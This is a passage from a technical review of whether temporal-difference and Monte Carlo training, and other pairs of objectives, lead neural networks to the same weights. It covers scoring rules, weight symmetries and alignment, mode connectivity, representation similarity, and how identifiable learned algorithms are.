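The TD weights have q₁ = q₂ = 1, which gives w = 4/11. MC training would keep changing the weights until w reaches 0.5, for instance at q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 4/3. That network would run TD as if the discount factor were 2/3 instead of 1/2. Here the two objectives lead to different weights that no symmetry maps onto each other.

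#### Finite depth

Limited depth also prevents a network from computing the true values exactly, even with one-hot features, so the experiment's networks could only approximate them. The two-state chain shows how much this matters when the step size is again the only trainable number. The table gives the step size at which each rule's average update is zero.

| Layers | MC | TD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.333 |
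| 2 | 1.386 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.365 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 1.341 | 1.333 |
| 30 | 1.336 | 1.333 |

The difference falls from 12.5 percent of the TD value at one layer to 0.2 percent at 30 layers. On this evidence, TD and MC can lead to almost the same weights in a deep network without sharing exactly the same minimiser.

The solutions approach each other, but they don't approach the TD weights, whose step size is 1. Each layer leaves a third of the error with a step size of 4/3 and half with a step size of 1, so 4/3 does better at any finite depth. At infinite depth, every step size between 0 and 2 gives the exact answer in this chain, so they all have the same loss. Training on many different chains would produce a different step size.

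#### Prompts that do not reveal the task

Without exact averages in the prompt, the network may not have enough information to determine a state's value. Suppose that state A gives a reward of 1 and state B gives 0, with a discount factor of 0.5. In half of the tasks the agent stays in A forever, and in the other half it moves to B and stays there. The value of A is 2 in the first half and 1 in the second. If the prompt contains no transition starting from A, the network can't distinguish the two kinds of task.

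Queries about A are equally common in both, so MC trains the output f towards the average value, 1.5. TD trains it towards 1 plus half of the network's own estimate of the next state's value. The next state is A half the time and B, with value 0, the other half, so the output settles at 4/3, the solution of f = 1 + f/4. Even a network that could represent any function of the prompt would learn different answers under the two objectives.

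The conflict arises because the second estimate in the TD target uses the same prompt as the first, which leaves out the transition that has just happened. If the program added the transition to the prompt, the network could recognise a task in which the agent stays in A, and could then predict 2. The average TD target would then be 1 + ½ × ½ × 2 = 1.5, the same as for MC.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this kind of consistent target. The model estimates the probability that a robot will complete its task, given everything that has happened so far. The ideal TD target is the same probability one step later, and the MC target is the eventual success or failure. Both have the same average, but the TD target varies less. TD tracked progress better on LIBERO, a collection of robot tasks, so targets with the same average did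 not guarantee equally good results from limited data.

The conflict doesn't arise in Wang, Chandra and Zhang's main runs, because the training prompts contain the exact transition probabilities. Training one model on each objective, with prompts that contain only short samples of transitions, would be a harder test of whether the weights agree.

### The same principle for probabilities

Objectives for probabilistic prediction follow a similar pattern. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasting the true distribution maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well.

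The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is strictly proper, and its negative is the next-symbol prediction loss described at the start. The Brier score is also strictly proper. It penalises the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). If an event has probability 0.7, both rules make 0.7 the best forecast. There are many such rules, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the search for a description of all of them, from McCarthy's 1956 result for finitely many outcomes to Gneiting and Raftery's general result in 2007.

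Two models that reach the optimum of different strictly proper rules must therefore make the same predictions, provided that they can represent the true probabilities, but their weights can differ. For example, a language model uses softmax to turn a list of scores into probabilities, and adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

When no choice of weights gives the true probabilities, the rules can have different minimisers. An example is a model with one weight q that must forecast a probability of q in one situation and 2q in another, where both situations are equally common.

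| True probabilities | Best q, log score | Best q, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.184 | 0.160 |

In the first row the truth is realisable, and both rules are minimised at it. In the second, the two rules weight the unavoidable errors differently. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* describes this kind of fitting as choosing the model closest to the data, with the scoring rule defining the distance. It also explains that two rules are equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Equivalent rules have the same minimisers even when the truth is not realisable.

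### When TD and MC learn different features

So far, the features were given as part of the task. In most reinforcement learning, the network also has to learn them, and theory provides clear cases in which TD and MC then give different results. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that describes each state by d learned features and predicts many value functions, each for a different artificial reward, as linear combinations of those features. There are fewer features than states, so the model cannot represent all the value functions exactly.

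The results concern the subspace the features span, because any invertible mixture of the features allows the same predictions. Suppose each artificial reward is 1 in a different state and 0 elsewhere, and training weights all states equally. The value functions are then the columns of (I − γT)⁻¹. MC learns the features that reconstruct these columns with the smallest squared error, which are the matrix's leading left singular vectors. A subspace can be a fixed point of TD only if T maps it into itself. When T has real eigenvectors that span the whole space, Le Lan and colleagues show that any set of eigenvectors other than those with the largest eigenvalues spans a subspace that is unstable under TD.

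A two-state example makes the difference visible. From both A and B, the agent always moves to A, the discount factor is 0.5, and the model may learn one feature. The matrix of value functions is

```
(I − γT)⁻¹  =  ⎡ 2  0 ⎤
               ⎣ 1  1 ⎦
```

Its leading left singular vector is proportional to (1, 0.62), so this is the MC feature. The eigenvector of T with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1), so the TD feature has the same value in both states. With two features instead of one, either method could represent every value function, and the disagreement would disappear.

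Le Lan and colleagues tested the theory on 30 random transition matrices with 50 states each, using three features and exact transition probabilities. TD, MC and residual gradient learned different subspaces, as predicted. TD and MC agreed when the transition matrix was symmetric, meaning that a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse, because the singular vectors and eigenvectors are then the same. In some chains, TD never converges. For example, with two features and three states visited in a fixed cycle, its subspace keeps rotating.

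These results count against a general rule that TD and MC lead to the same weights. They are consistent with the Transformer experiment because its one-hot features remove the bottleneck. The analysis also updates each state's features separately and assumes that the linear weights adjust instantly, which a neural network does not do. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) says it is generally difficult to determine exactly which features extra training tasks produce in neural networks.

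Temporal-difference (TD) and Monte Carlo (MC) learning can reach the same values by different paths. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) compares their average updates in continuous time. Under MC, the value estimates move in a straight line from their starting point to the true values. Under TD, the transition matrix shapes the path, even in an environment without rewards.

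Suppose the original two-state chain has no reward, and the estimates start at 1 for A and 0 for B. MC and TD both eventually reach zero for both states. After two units of time, the MC estimates are 0.14 and 0, still in the original proportion. The TD estimates are 0.25 and 0.12, because each update has moved some of A's estimate to B. If training stops early, a network can therefore retain traces of its objective that longer training would have removed.

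## Comparisons across objectives in larger models

Larger language and vision models have no known target like θ^TD, so researchers compare them with each other. They can compare the models' weights, behaviour or activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes from an input. Most weight comparisons involve models trained on the same objective. Comparisons across objectives mostly use activations, which can match even when the weights differ.

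### Why subtracting the weights fails

Most layers of a large network contain hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, changes the network's list of weights but not its output, a property called permutation symmetry.

A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show the problem. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each pair in the table gives a unit's incoming and outgoing weight.

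| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

A and B compute the same function, but their weights are 4 apart, more than the length of either weight vector (about 3.5). Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input, because the incoming weights cancel. A real network has too many orderings of its units to try them all. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a simple network with three layers of 512 units.

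Transformers also have a rotation symmetry. For each position in a text, a Transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Rotating this vector, and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it to match, leaves the output unchanged, provided the normalisation between layers is compatible with rotation. RMSNorm is, because it only rescales the vector according to its length, which rotation preserves. Attention heads run in parallel and their results are added, so reordering them also leaves the output unchanged. Within each head, the key and query matrices have the freedom described earlier, as do the value and output matrices.

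These symmetries make the raw distance between two large models' weights nearly useless for comparing objectives. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated weight vectors are almost perpendicular, so if they have the same length, they are about 1.41 times that length apart. If two runs on the same objective are already that far apart, changing the objective can hardly increase the distance.

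### Aligning two networks

Alignment reorders or rotates one network, without changing its function, until its weights resemble the other's as closely as possible. The fastest method in *Git Re-Basin*, weight matching, needs no data:

1. Pick a layer at random.
2. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products.
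3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's units accordingly.
4. Move on to another layer, and continue until no pairing changes.

In the two-unit example, pairing the units in their given order scores 2 + 2 = 4, while swapping them scores 10 + 2 = 12. The method therefore swaps them, which makes the two networks identical. With several hidden layers, reordering one also reorders the inputs of the next, so the method has to revisit layers. It always stops, but it may not find the best pairing, because that problem is NP-hard.

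To test an alignment, researchers usually measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

Ainsworth and colleagues eliminated the barrier for simple networks on handwritten digits and for wide versions of ResNet, a common image network, on the small images of CIFAR-10. A barrier remained at standard width. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, alignment reduced the barrier by 67 percent. They also constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect, so the architecture alone does not guarantee connectivity, which also depends on which solutions training finds.

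Reordering is not enough for Transformers, so Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) added the other symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Their method first rewrites the normalisation layers as RMSNorm. It then multiplies each head's query matrix by its key matrix, and its value matrix by its output matrix, because the individual matrices can vary without changing these products or what the head computes. Next, it finds a single rotation that brings B's residual stream as close as possible to A's, and matches B's heads and hidden units to A's.

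A final stage, learned matching, refines the result. The program mixes A with the aligned B in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the mixture's training loss, and adjusts the rotation and pairings to reduce that loss. At each step it replaces the adjusted matrices with the nearest true rotation and permutations, so that B still computes the same function.

The experiments used Vision Transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches, and two small GPT-2-style language models. All the models had six layers. The table shows the loss barriers.

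| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 means that the mixed model at the worst point on the line typically assigns the correct next token about two-thirds as much probability as the original models do. Without alignment, it assigns about 1 percent as much.

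The initial rotation was essentially arbitrary, with angles spread almost evenly around the circle. We can therefore infer little about the coordinates of one run's residual stream from those of another. Learned matching barely changed the pairings and made only small corrections to the rotation.

### What a low-loss path shows

After alignment, a low barrier means that both networks lie in one region of good solutions, but their weights can still differ. In the earlier toy loss, (ab − 1)², the solutions a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½ have clearly different weights, yet the path between them is almost flat, with a loss of only 0.016 at the midpoint (1.5, 0.75). A high barrier can also separate two solutions that compute the same function. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same product, but the loss at their midpoint is 1.

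According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight-line connectivity usually fails for raw weights but often holds once the symmetries are taken into account. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that solutions from independent runs are rarely isolated and instead lie in large connected regions of low loss. The line of TD minimisers with different step sizes is a small example of such a region. If large models behave similarly, different objectives may at best lead to the same connected region rather than the same weights.

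Theus and colleagues only aligned pairs of models that shared an objective. Their definition of connectivity also assumes a single loss, so a comparison across objectives would have to measure the barrier under both losses. Mixtures of the two models' weights could predict next words well along the entire path but fail to fill in masked words halfway.

Language models raise a further difficulty because changing the objective often changes the attention mask too. Next-word models normally attend only to the text on the left, while masked-word models attend to both sides. As in the TD experiment, the same matrices can perform different computations under different masks.

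### How much runs with the same objective differ

The TD and MC comparison lacked a baseline for the distance between two runs on the same objective. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides part of this baseline for larger models. It covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, counting the original runs. Runs of the same size use the same text collection and 143,000 training steps, and differ only in their seed.

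Models trained with the same objective but different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often gave different answers to individual questions. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level, was about 0.5 between each run and the run with seed 0 from roughly step 10,000 until the end. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it would be for evenly spread answers to four-choice questions, a κ of 0.5 means that the two runs gave the same answer to about 63 percent of questions.

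Agreement was higher early in training, with a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers at that point.

Their weight analysis divides training into phases using summary statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and the spread of singular values. Most runs passed through the same phases at about the same steps. Two of the ten runs at the largest size did not, and both also had sudden jumps in loss and low final accuracy. Many such statistics stay the same when hidden units are reordered, so they can be compared across seeds, but they do not show whether the weights themselves match.

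The study also reports that representations remain similar across seeds. Its evidence is that simple classifiers, called probes, extracted grammatical and other information about equally well from each run. It measured the angle between representations only for successive checkpoints of the same run, not between seeds.

### Testing whether hidden units correspond

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared individual weights to detect whether one model derives from another, for example by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data). Their basic test takes a weight matrix from each of two models, A and B, in which each row holds one hidden unit's incoming weights. It computes the cosine between every row in A's matrix and every row in B's, then finds the best one-to-one pairing.

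If B derives from A, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The test measures how closely the pairing follows this order with Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is how many places unit i's partner lies from position i. With five units of which only the last two are swapped, Σ dᵢ² = 2 and r = 0.9. For models with independent starting weights, every order is equally likely, because random initialisation and standard optimisers treat all hidden units alike. The test can therefore convert r into an exact p-value, and it combines the p-values from all layers.

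Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all 69. The p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were too small for the computer to represent, even for Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

The most relevant result compares two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture, trained with the same objective and dataset but different starting weights and data order. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion training tokens, the p-values were 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82. The order of units in one model therefore gave no detectable information about the order in the other.

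Permutation symmetry predicts this, and the two models could still have had the same units in a different order. A more robust version of the test addresses this possibility. In these models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. The test pairs the units across the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two pairings agree. If both models contained the same units in a different order, the pairings would agree.

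For the OLMo pair, the p-values at the four checkpoints were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Only the last is even weak evidence of a correspondence, and it could be chance. For the 141 unrelated pairs of Llama-type models, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if there were no correspondence. The test is quite sensitive. A layer in these models has about 11,000 hidden units, and if the two pairings agreed on just 3 percent of them and were otherwise random, the p-value for that layer would be about 0.001.

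This is evidence against the idea that separate runs learn the same units in a different order. It isn't conclusive, because the pairing step could miss units that are only loosely similar, and the OLMo runs stopped at less than 1 percent of the tokens used for Llama 2. The low loss barriers between small GPT-2 models suggest that separate runs have a good deal in common, but two networks can lie in the same loss valley without matching unit for unit.

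### Comparing objectives through activations

Two early studies of language models used activations, which avoid some of these problems. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compared translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction, and found that activations differed more between objectives than between seeds. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022) probed models trained on five objectives, some with little linguistic content, and the probes performed similarly on all five. The two results are compatible, because different activations can contain the same information.

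Vision models offer a wider choice of objectives. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models. Some were trained to classify labelled images, some to match images with text, and some by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels and can involve, for instance, reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

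The main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y contain the activations of two networks for the same images, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose that each network describes three images by a single number. If one network gives 1, 0 and −1 and the other gives −2, 0 and 2, CKA is 1. If the second gives 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0. Rotating or reordering the activations does not change the result, so the networks need no alignment.

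Ciernik and colleagues calculated CKA for all pairs of models on 23 image datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on others, with an average correlation between datasets of 0.76. The correlation was highest among self-supervised models and lowest for comparisons of image-text models with classifiers. Architecture made little difference, and model size made less difference than the objective.

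The title is accurate but easy to misread. It refers to the objective's strong effect on how *consistent* the similarities were, not how *large* they were. Image-text models, for example, had the most similar activations, but the similarities among self-supervised models were more consistent.

The study's design limits what it can show about whether the objective alone changes what a network learns, because the models came from many sources and the objective often varied with the data. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. The main analysis groups models by objective, data, architecture and size, so it doesn't allow a comparison between the distance across objectives and the distance across seeds. The TD and MC feature experiments described earlier isolate the objective better, but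 they use far simpler models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis, also concerns activations. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024. Ciernik and colleagues summarise it as the claim that models converge towards a shared representation space as they get better at their tasks, whatever their objective and whether they train on images or text.

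There is a good argument that larger models trained on different objectives should learn similar representations. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a single narrow one. If all the tasks depend on the same facts about the world, a sufficiently capable network has to represent those facts whichever task it was trained on. Larger networks are also better able to find representations that work for many tasks. Ciernik and colleagues cite earlier work that found that copies of a network with different starting weights become more similar as the network gets wider.

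Their own results support the hypothesis only on some datasets. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, pairs of models with similar accuracy tended to have similar activations, and no two accurate models had very different activations. On ImageNet, however, many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar. A varied dataset may offer more ways to recognise an object, for instance by its surroundings, so models could perform well without sharing one representation.

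Even perfect convergence of this kind would not determine the weights. Two networks can have a CKA of 1 when their activations differ by any rotation, and different layers can produce the same activations in different ways. Proper scoring rules also determine only the predictions, not the weights.

### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture end up with weights in a shared low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of starting weights, data and task. They stack the corresponding weight matrices of many models, subtract an average, and find the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuild each model using only those directions and test whether it still works.

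Vision Transformers rebuilt with 16 directions per layer had an accuracy of 94.1 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for the originals. For five models that weren't used to find the directions, rebuilding reduced accuracy from 91.3 to 87.8 percent.

Kaushik and colleagues also analysed 500 LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a fixed language model. They rebuilt the adapters for nine held-out tasks using the main directions found in other adapters. The rebuilt adapters' score, which measures overlap with reference answers, was 55.8 when the directions came from 50 adapters and 72.3 when they came from 450, compared with 73.7 for the original adapters. The directions left over after removing the main ones worked far worse, so the choice of subspace matters.

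How surprising this is depends on how independent the models were.

| Collection | Models | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | one shared base model |
| Vision Transformers | about 500 | public models, described as varied |
| GPT-2 | 177 | public models, more than 90 from one account |
| LLaMA3-8B | 50 | fine-tuned from existing models |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | fine-tuned from one base model |
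| StyleGAN2 (image generation) | 20 | mostly separate, a few fine-tuned |
| Geometry Distributions (3D shapes) | 20 | separate |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | separate |

At least 508 of the more than 1,200 models share a base model within their collection, and the 50 LLaMA models were also fine-tuned. The GPT-2 models from the single account have names that combine one model type with various software projects, which suggests that they are also closely related. The paper describes the Vision Transformers as having different losses and starting weights, but it leaves controlled experiments on individual factors to future work, so it does not isolate the effect of the objective.

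A shared base model is a simpler explanation for much of the result. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only modestly, so models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their weights and, as the independence tests show, the order of their hidden units. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues had already found, in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models*, that well-performing fine-tuned models occupy well-defined regions of weight space.

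The algorithm of Kaushik and colleagues compares matrices of the same shape without first reordering or rotating the models into alignment. Because of rotation symmetry, the residual streams of separately trained Transformers have unrelated orientations, so their main directions should not normally coincide. If they coincide across hundreds of Transformers, common ancestry is the first explanation to check.

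The best evidence against this objection comes from the models trained from scratch, most clearly the nine ResNet-50 networks. Their training data ranged from everyday photographs to medical scans and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of these networks, each using only directions found in the other eight. The rebuilt networks averaged 77.9 percent accuracy when the directions covered 80 percent of the variation and 80.9 percent when they covered 95 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the originals.

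But this test compares very small pieces of the networks. ResNet-50 slides small filters across an image, and the method treats each filter as a separate point. Most of the filters that affect the result are 3 by 3, so each has nine numbers and the shared subspace lies within a nine-dimensional space. In 36 of the 52 filter layers after the first, the filters are 1 by 1, so each is a single number and there is nothing to compress. The result shows that image networks use similar small filters whatever their training data. The test doesn't measure whether the networks connect those filters in the same way, and most of a network's computation lies in the connections.

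The 3D models avoid this limitation because they have ordinary weight matrices. Each of the 20 models was trained from scratch on a different shape. Rebuilding them from directions that each model had helped to determine still made them less accurate, increasing the average distance from the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087. All 20 also had the same type of objective.

A shared subspace does not make the weights equal either. Each model has its own coefficients, which determine its position within the subspace and distinguish one task from another. Two models can share all 16 directions in a layer and still have very different coefficients for every one of them.

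## Whether matching weights mean there is only one learned algorithm

Suppose that TD and MC training really do lead to the same weights. Getting from there to a unique learned algorithm takes several steps:

1. TD training and MC training end at the same weights.
2. Those weights carry out one identifiable algorithm.
3. Nothing in the network's design forced that outcome.
4. So this algorithm is the one that such training finds.

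The conclusion is broader than the evidence, which comes from two objectives, one network design and a few families of small tasks. The premises also have problems.

### How closely the weights have to match

Both objectives produced the TD pattern at every depth and chain size that Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested, but the published averages do not establish that the weights are equal.

The argument holds as long as both objectives lead to weights that perform TD, even if the weights are not identical. There is good evidence that both do.

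### One set of weights, several correct descriptions

The case that the learned algorithm is TD is unusually strong, because Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that with the TD weights, every layer performs a TD step on every prompt with the right layout. Interpretations of larger networks usually rest on a finite number of tests.

But other descriptions can fit the same weights equally well. With one-hot features and exact averages in the prompt, a network with l layers outputs r + γTr + … + (γT)ˡ⁻¹r, which is the expected sum of the first l discounted rewards. A 30-layer network with the TD weights therefore gives the answer that a Monte Carlo program would approach by averaging more 30-step walks. Dynamic programming, which computes values from known transition probabilities, gives the same answer after 30 rounds. On the training prompts, the estimates after each layer fit all three descriptions: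 TD, Monte Carlo and dynamic programming.

The MC-trained networks don't simulate any walks, but what they compute is still related to their training rule. If their step size is 1, they compute the average of their training target, cut off after 30 rewards instead of 200. With a smaller step size, they compute a similar average over walks of different lengths.

The descriptions imply different estimates on other prompts. Suppose the context for the two-state chain lists A twice and B once. A layer with the TD weights adds A's reward of 1 twice, so its first estimate for A is 2, while dynamic programming and the expected first reward both give 1. Contexts of sampled transitions often repeat a state, so TD better describes what the weights do in general, although the training prompts alone could not establish this.

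Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics and called an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers accept. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation has to specify an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates, and which units carry it out.

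They searched in both directions. Starting from the units, they ran every part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign logic gates to the units that matched the units' activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total.

The study started with the algorithm, taking two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. For each formula, it looked for units that behaved like the formula's intermediate results, then changed those units' activations to check that the output changed as the formula predicted. It found 159 ways to place a formula in the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each formula.

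As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The case for a single algorithm is stronger for the TD network than for these examples. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily pass the tests. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The proof for the TD weights covers infinitely many prompts. With five states, only 11 of the 242 entries in P and Q are nonzero, which leaves no spare weights to implement a second mechanism.

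Language models don't have this advantage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varies the inputs and concludes that methods for finding circuits return structurally different but interchangeable ones in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a group of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and substituting activations from other inputs, gave completely different results for which neurons mattered.

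Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations need not be a problem if the goal is to predict or control a network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, which posit different entities and predict the same experiments. But this doesn't help someone who claims that the learned algorithm is unique, because that claim is about which explanation is right.

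### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Research on in-context regression shows that researchers can keep disputing what to call an algorithm even when the measurements are clear. The uniqueness theorems address the same task and settle the single-layer case, so the dispute is about deeper networks.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a standard 12-layer Transformer on sequences of up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. They then froze the network, trained a new linear readout for each layer, and compared each layer's predictions with successive steps of known methods.

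The two main candidates differ in speed. Write X for the matrix of inputs, y for the labels and S for XᵀX. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction by a fixed factor per step. The iterative form of Newton's method improves an approximate inverse M of S by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM,

and its estimate is MXᵀy. Along a direction in which S has the value s and M the value m, the remaining error is e = 1 − sm. Inserting the rule gives 1 − 2sm + s²m² = e², so each iteration squares the error. Starting from 0.9, five iterations reduce it to 0.034. Gradient descent with a factor of 0.9 takes 32 steps to get there.

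If M starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, k Newton iterations give exactly the same estimate as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent. Newton's method then follows the same sequence of estimates but skips most of them. A single prediction therefore can't distinguish the two methods, but how far each layer advances the estimate along that sequence can.

On this measure, the trained network resembled Newton's method. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially. Fu and colleagues also made the problem harder by giving half the directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the network still matched 21 Newton iterations, as before.

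They claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error. BFGS, another such method, matched the layers in a similar way. They also proved that a Transformer can run Newton's method exactly, but their construction needs one layer per iteration and eight more for setup and readout. With 12 layers it could run only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched, so the trained network is not using this construction.

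Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, then showed that both sides can be right about the same network. They analysed GD++, a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had found in trained linear Transformers. Each layer takes a gradient step and also transforms the inputs:

x ← (I + ωΣ)x,

where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over the current inputs and ω is a trained number. The transformation can make the directions more equal, so that the next gradient step makes progress in all of them. With suitable settings, the number of layers needed for an error of ε grows only as log log(1/ε), which is typical of Newton's method. GD++ is therefore gradient descent with a changing preconditioner, and it is also a second-order method. Fu and colleagues cite the result as support for their own claim.

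Researchers have not since agreed on what to call the learned algorithm. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) still sums up the earlier findings as "basically the gradient descent algorithm", with one partial exception.

Describing the learned algorithm as "gradient descent" may also not have been much of a discovery. One gradient descent step from zero weights only multiplies labels by inputs and adds up the results, and a linear attention layer can do little else. GD++ has an extra adjustable number, which makes a good fit easier. Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that every layer of every linear Transformer, trained or not, predicts by applying an implicit weight vector to the query, so finding such a vector is not evidence that the network learned to optimise.

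Generalizing from these models to language models is an even larger step. When someone prompts a language model with the capitals of France and England and then asks about Germany, the examples mainly indicate which task is meant. The model must have learned the answer in pretraining, and there is no function to fit. The regression results do not show that language models learn from such prompts by gradient descent on their activations.

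### Which rivals the design allowed

Training can only show a preference for TD if other algorithms were available. Residual gradient was. It uses the same P as TD, and its Q differs only in the second row of blocks:

```
              ⎡ −I  I  0 ⎤                       ⎡ −I   I  0 ⎤
  TD:   Q  =  ⎢  0  0  0 ⎥   Residual            ⎢  I  −I  0 ⎥
              ⎣  0  0  0 ⎦   gradient:     Q  =  ⎣  0   0  0 ⎦
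```

The extra blocks change the direction in which w is updated. TD moves w along φᵢ, the features of the state the agent left. Residual gradient moves it along φᵢ − γφ′ᵢ, so it raises the estimate for that state and lowers the estimate for the next one. In the two-state chain, after the first layer, TD gives 1 for A and 0 for B, while residual gradient gives 0.75 and −0.25.

Both matrices fit the same network and the restricted weight space in the proofs of Wang, Chandra and Zhang. At infinite depth, both have zero NEU loss under either objective. Yet looped networks with several layers ended with the TD pattern whenever the tasks were varied enough. This is the best evidence that training favours one algorithm over another. The likely reason is that TD removes more of the error in a limited number of layers. Wang, Blaser and colleagues compare this outcome with the history of reinforcement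 learning, where researchers came to prefer TD after trying the alternatives.

The absence of TD(λ) is a different matter. It needs another mask, shown here for three transitions and a query:

```
⎡ 1   0  0  0 ⎤
⎢ λ   1  0  0 ⎥
⎢ λ²  λ  1  0 ⎥
⎣ 0   0  0  0 ⎦
```

With this mask, the TD error of a transition also corrects the states visited before it, weighted by λ for the previous state and λ² for the one before that. At λ = 0 the mask is the ordinary one. Training cannot change the mask, so it could not have produced TD(λ) or, at λ = 1, Monte Carlo. It also could not have produced average-reward TD, which estimates the rate of reward without discounting. Wang, Blaser and colleagues' construction for that algorithm needs a second attention head and an extra row of memory in the prompt.

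Other design choices narrowed the options further. The prompt already pairs each state with its discounted successor and reward, so computing the TD error takes only a subtraction.

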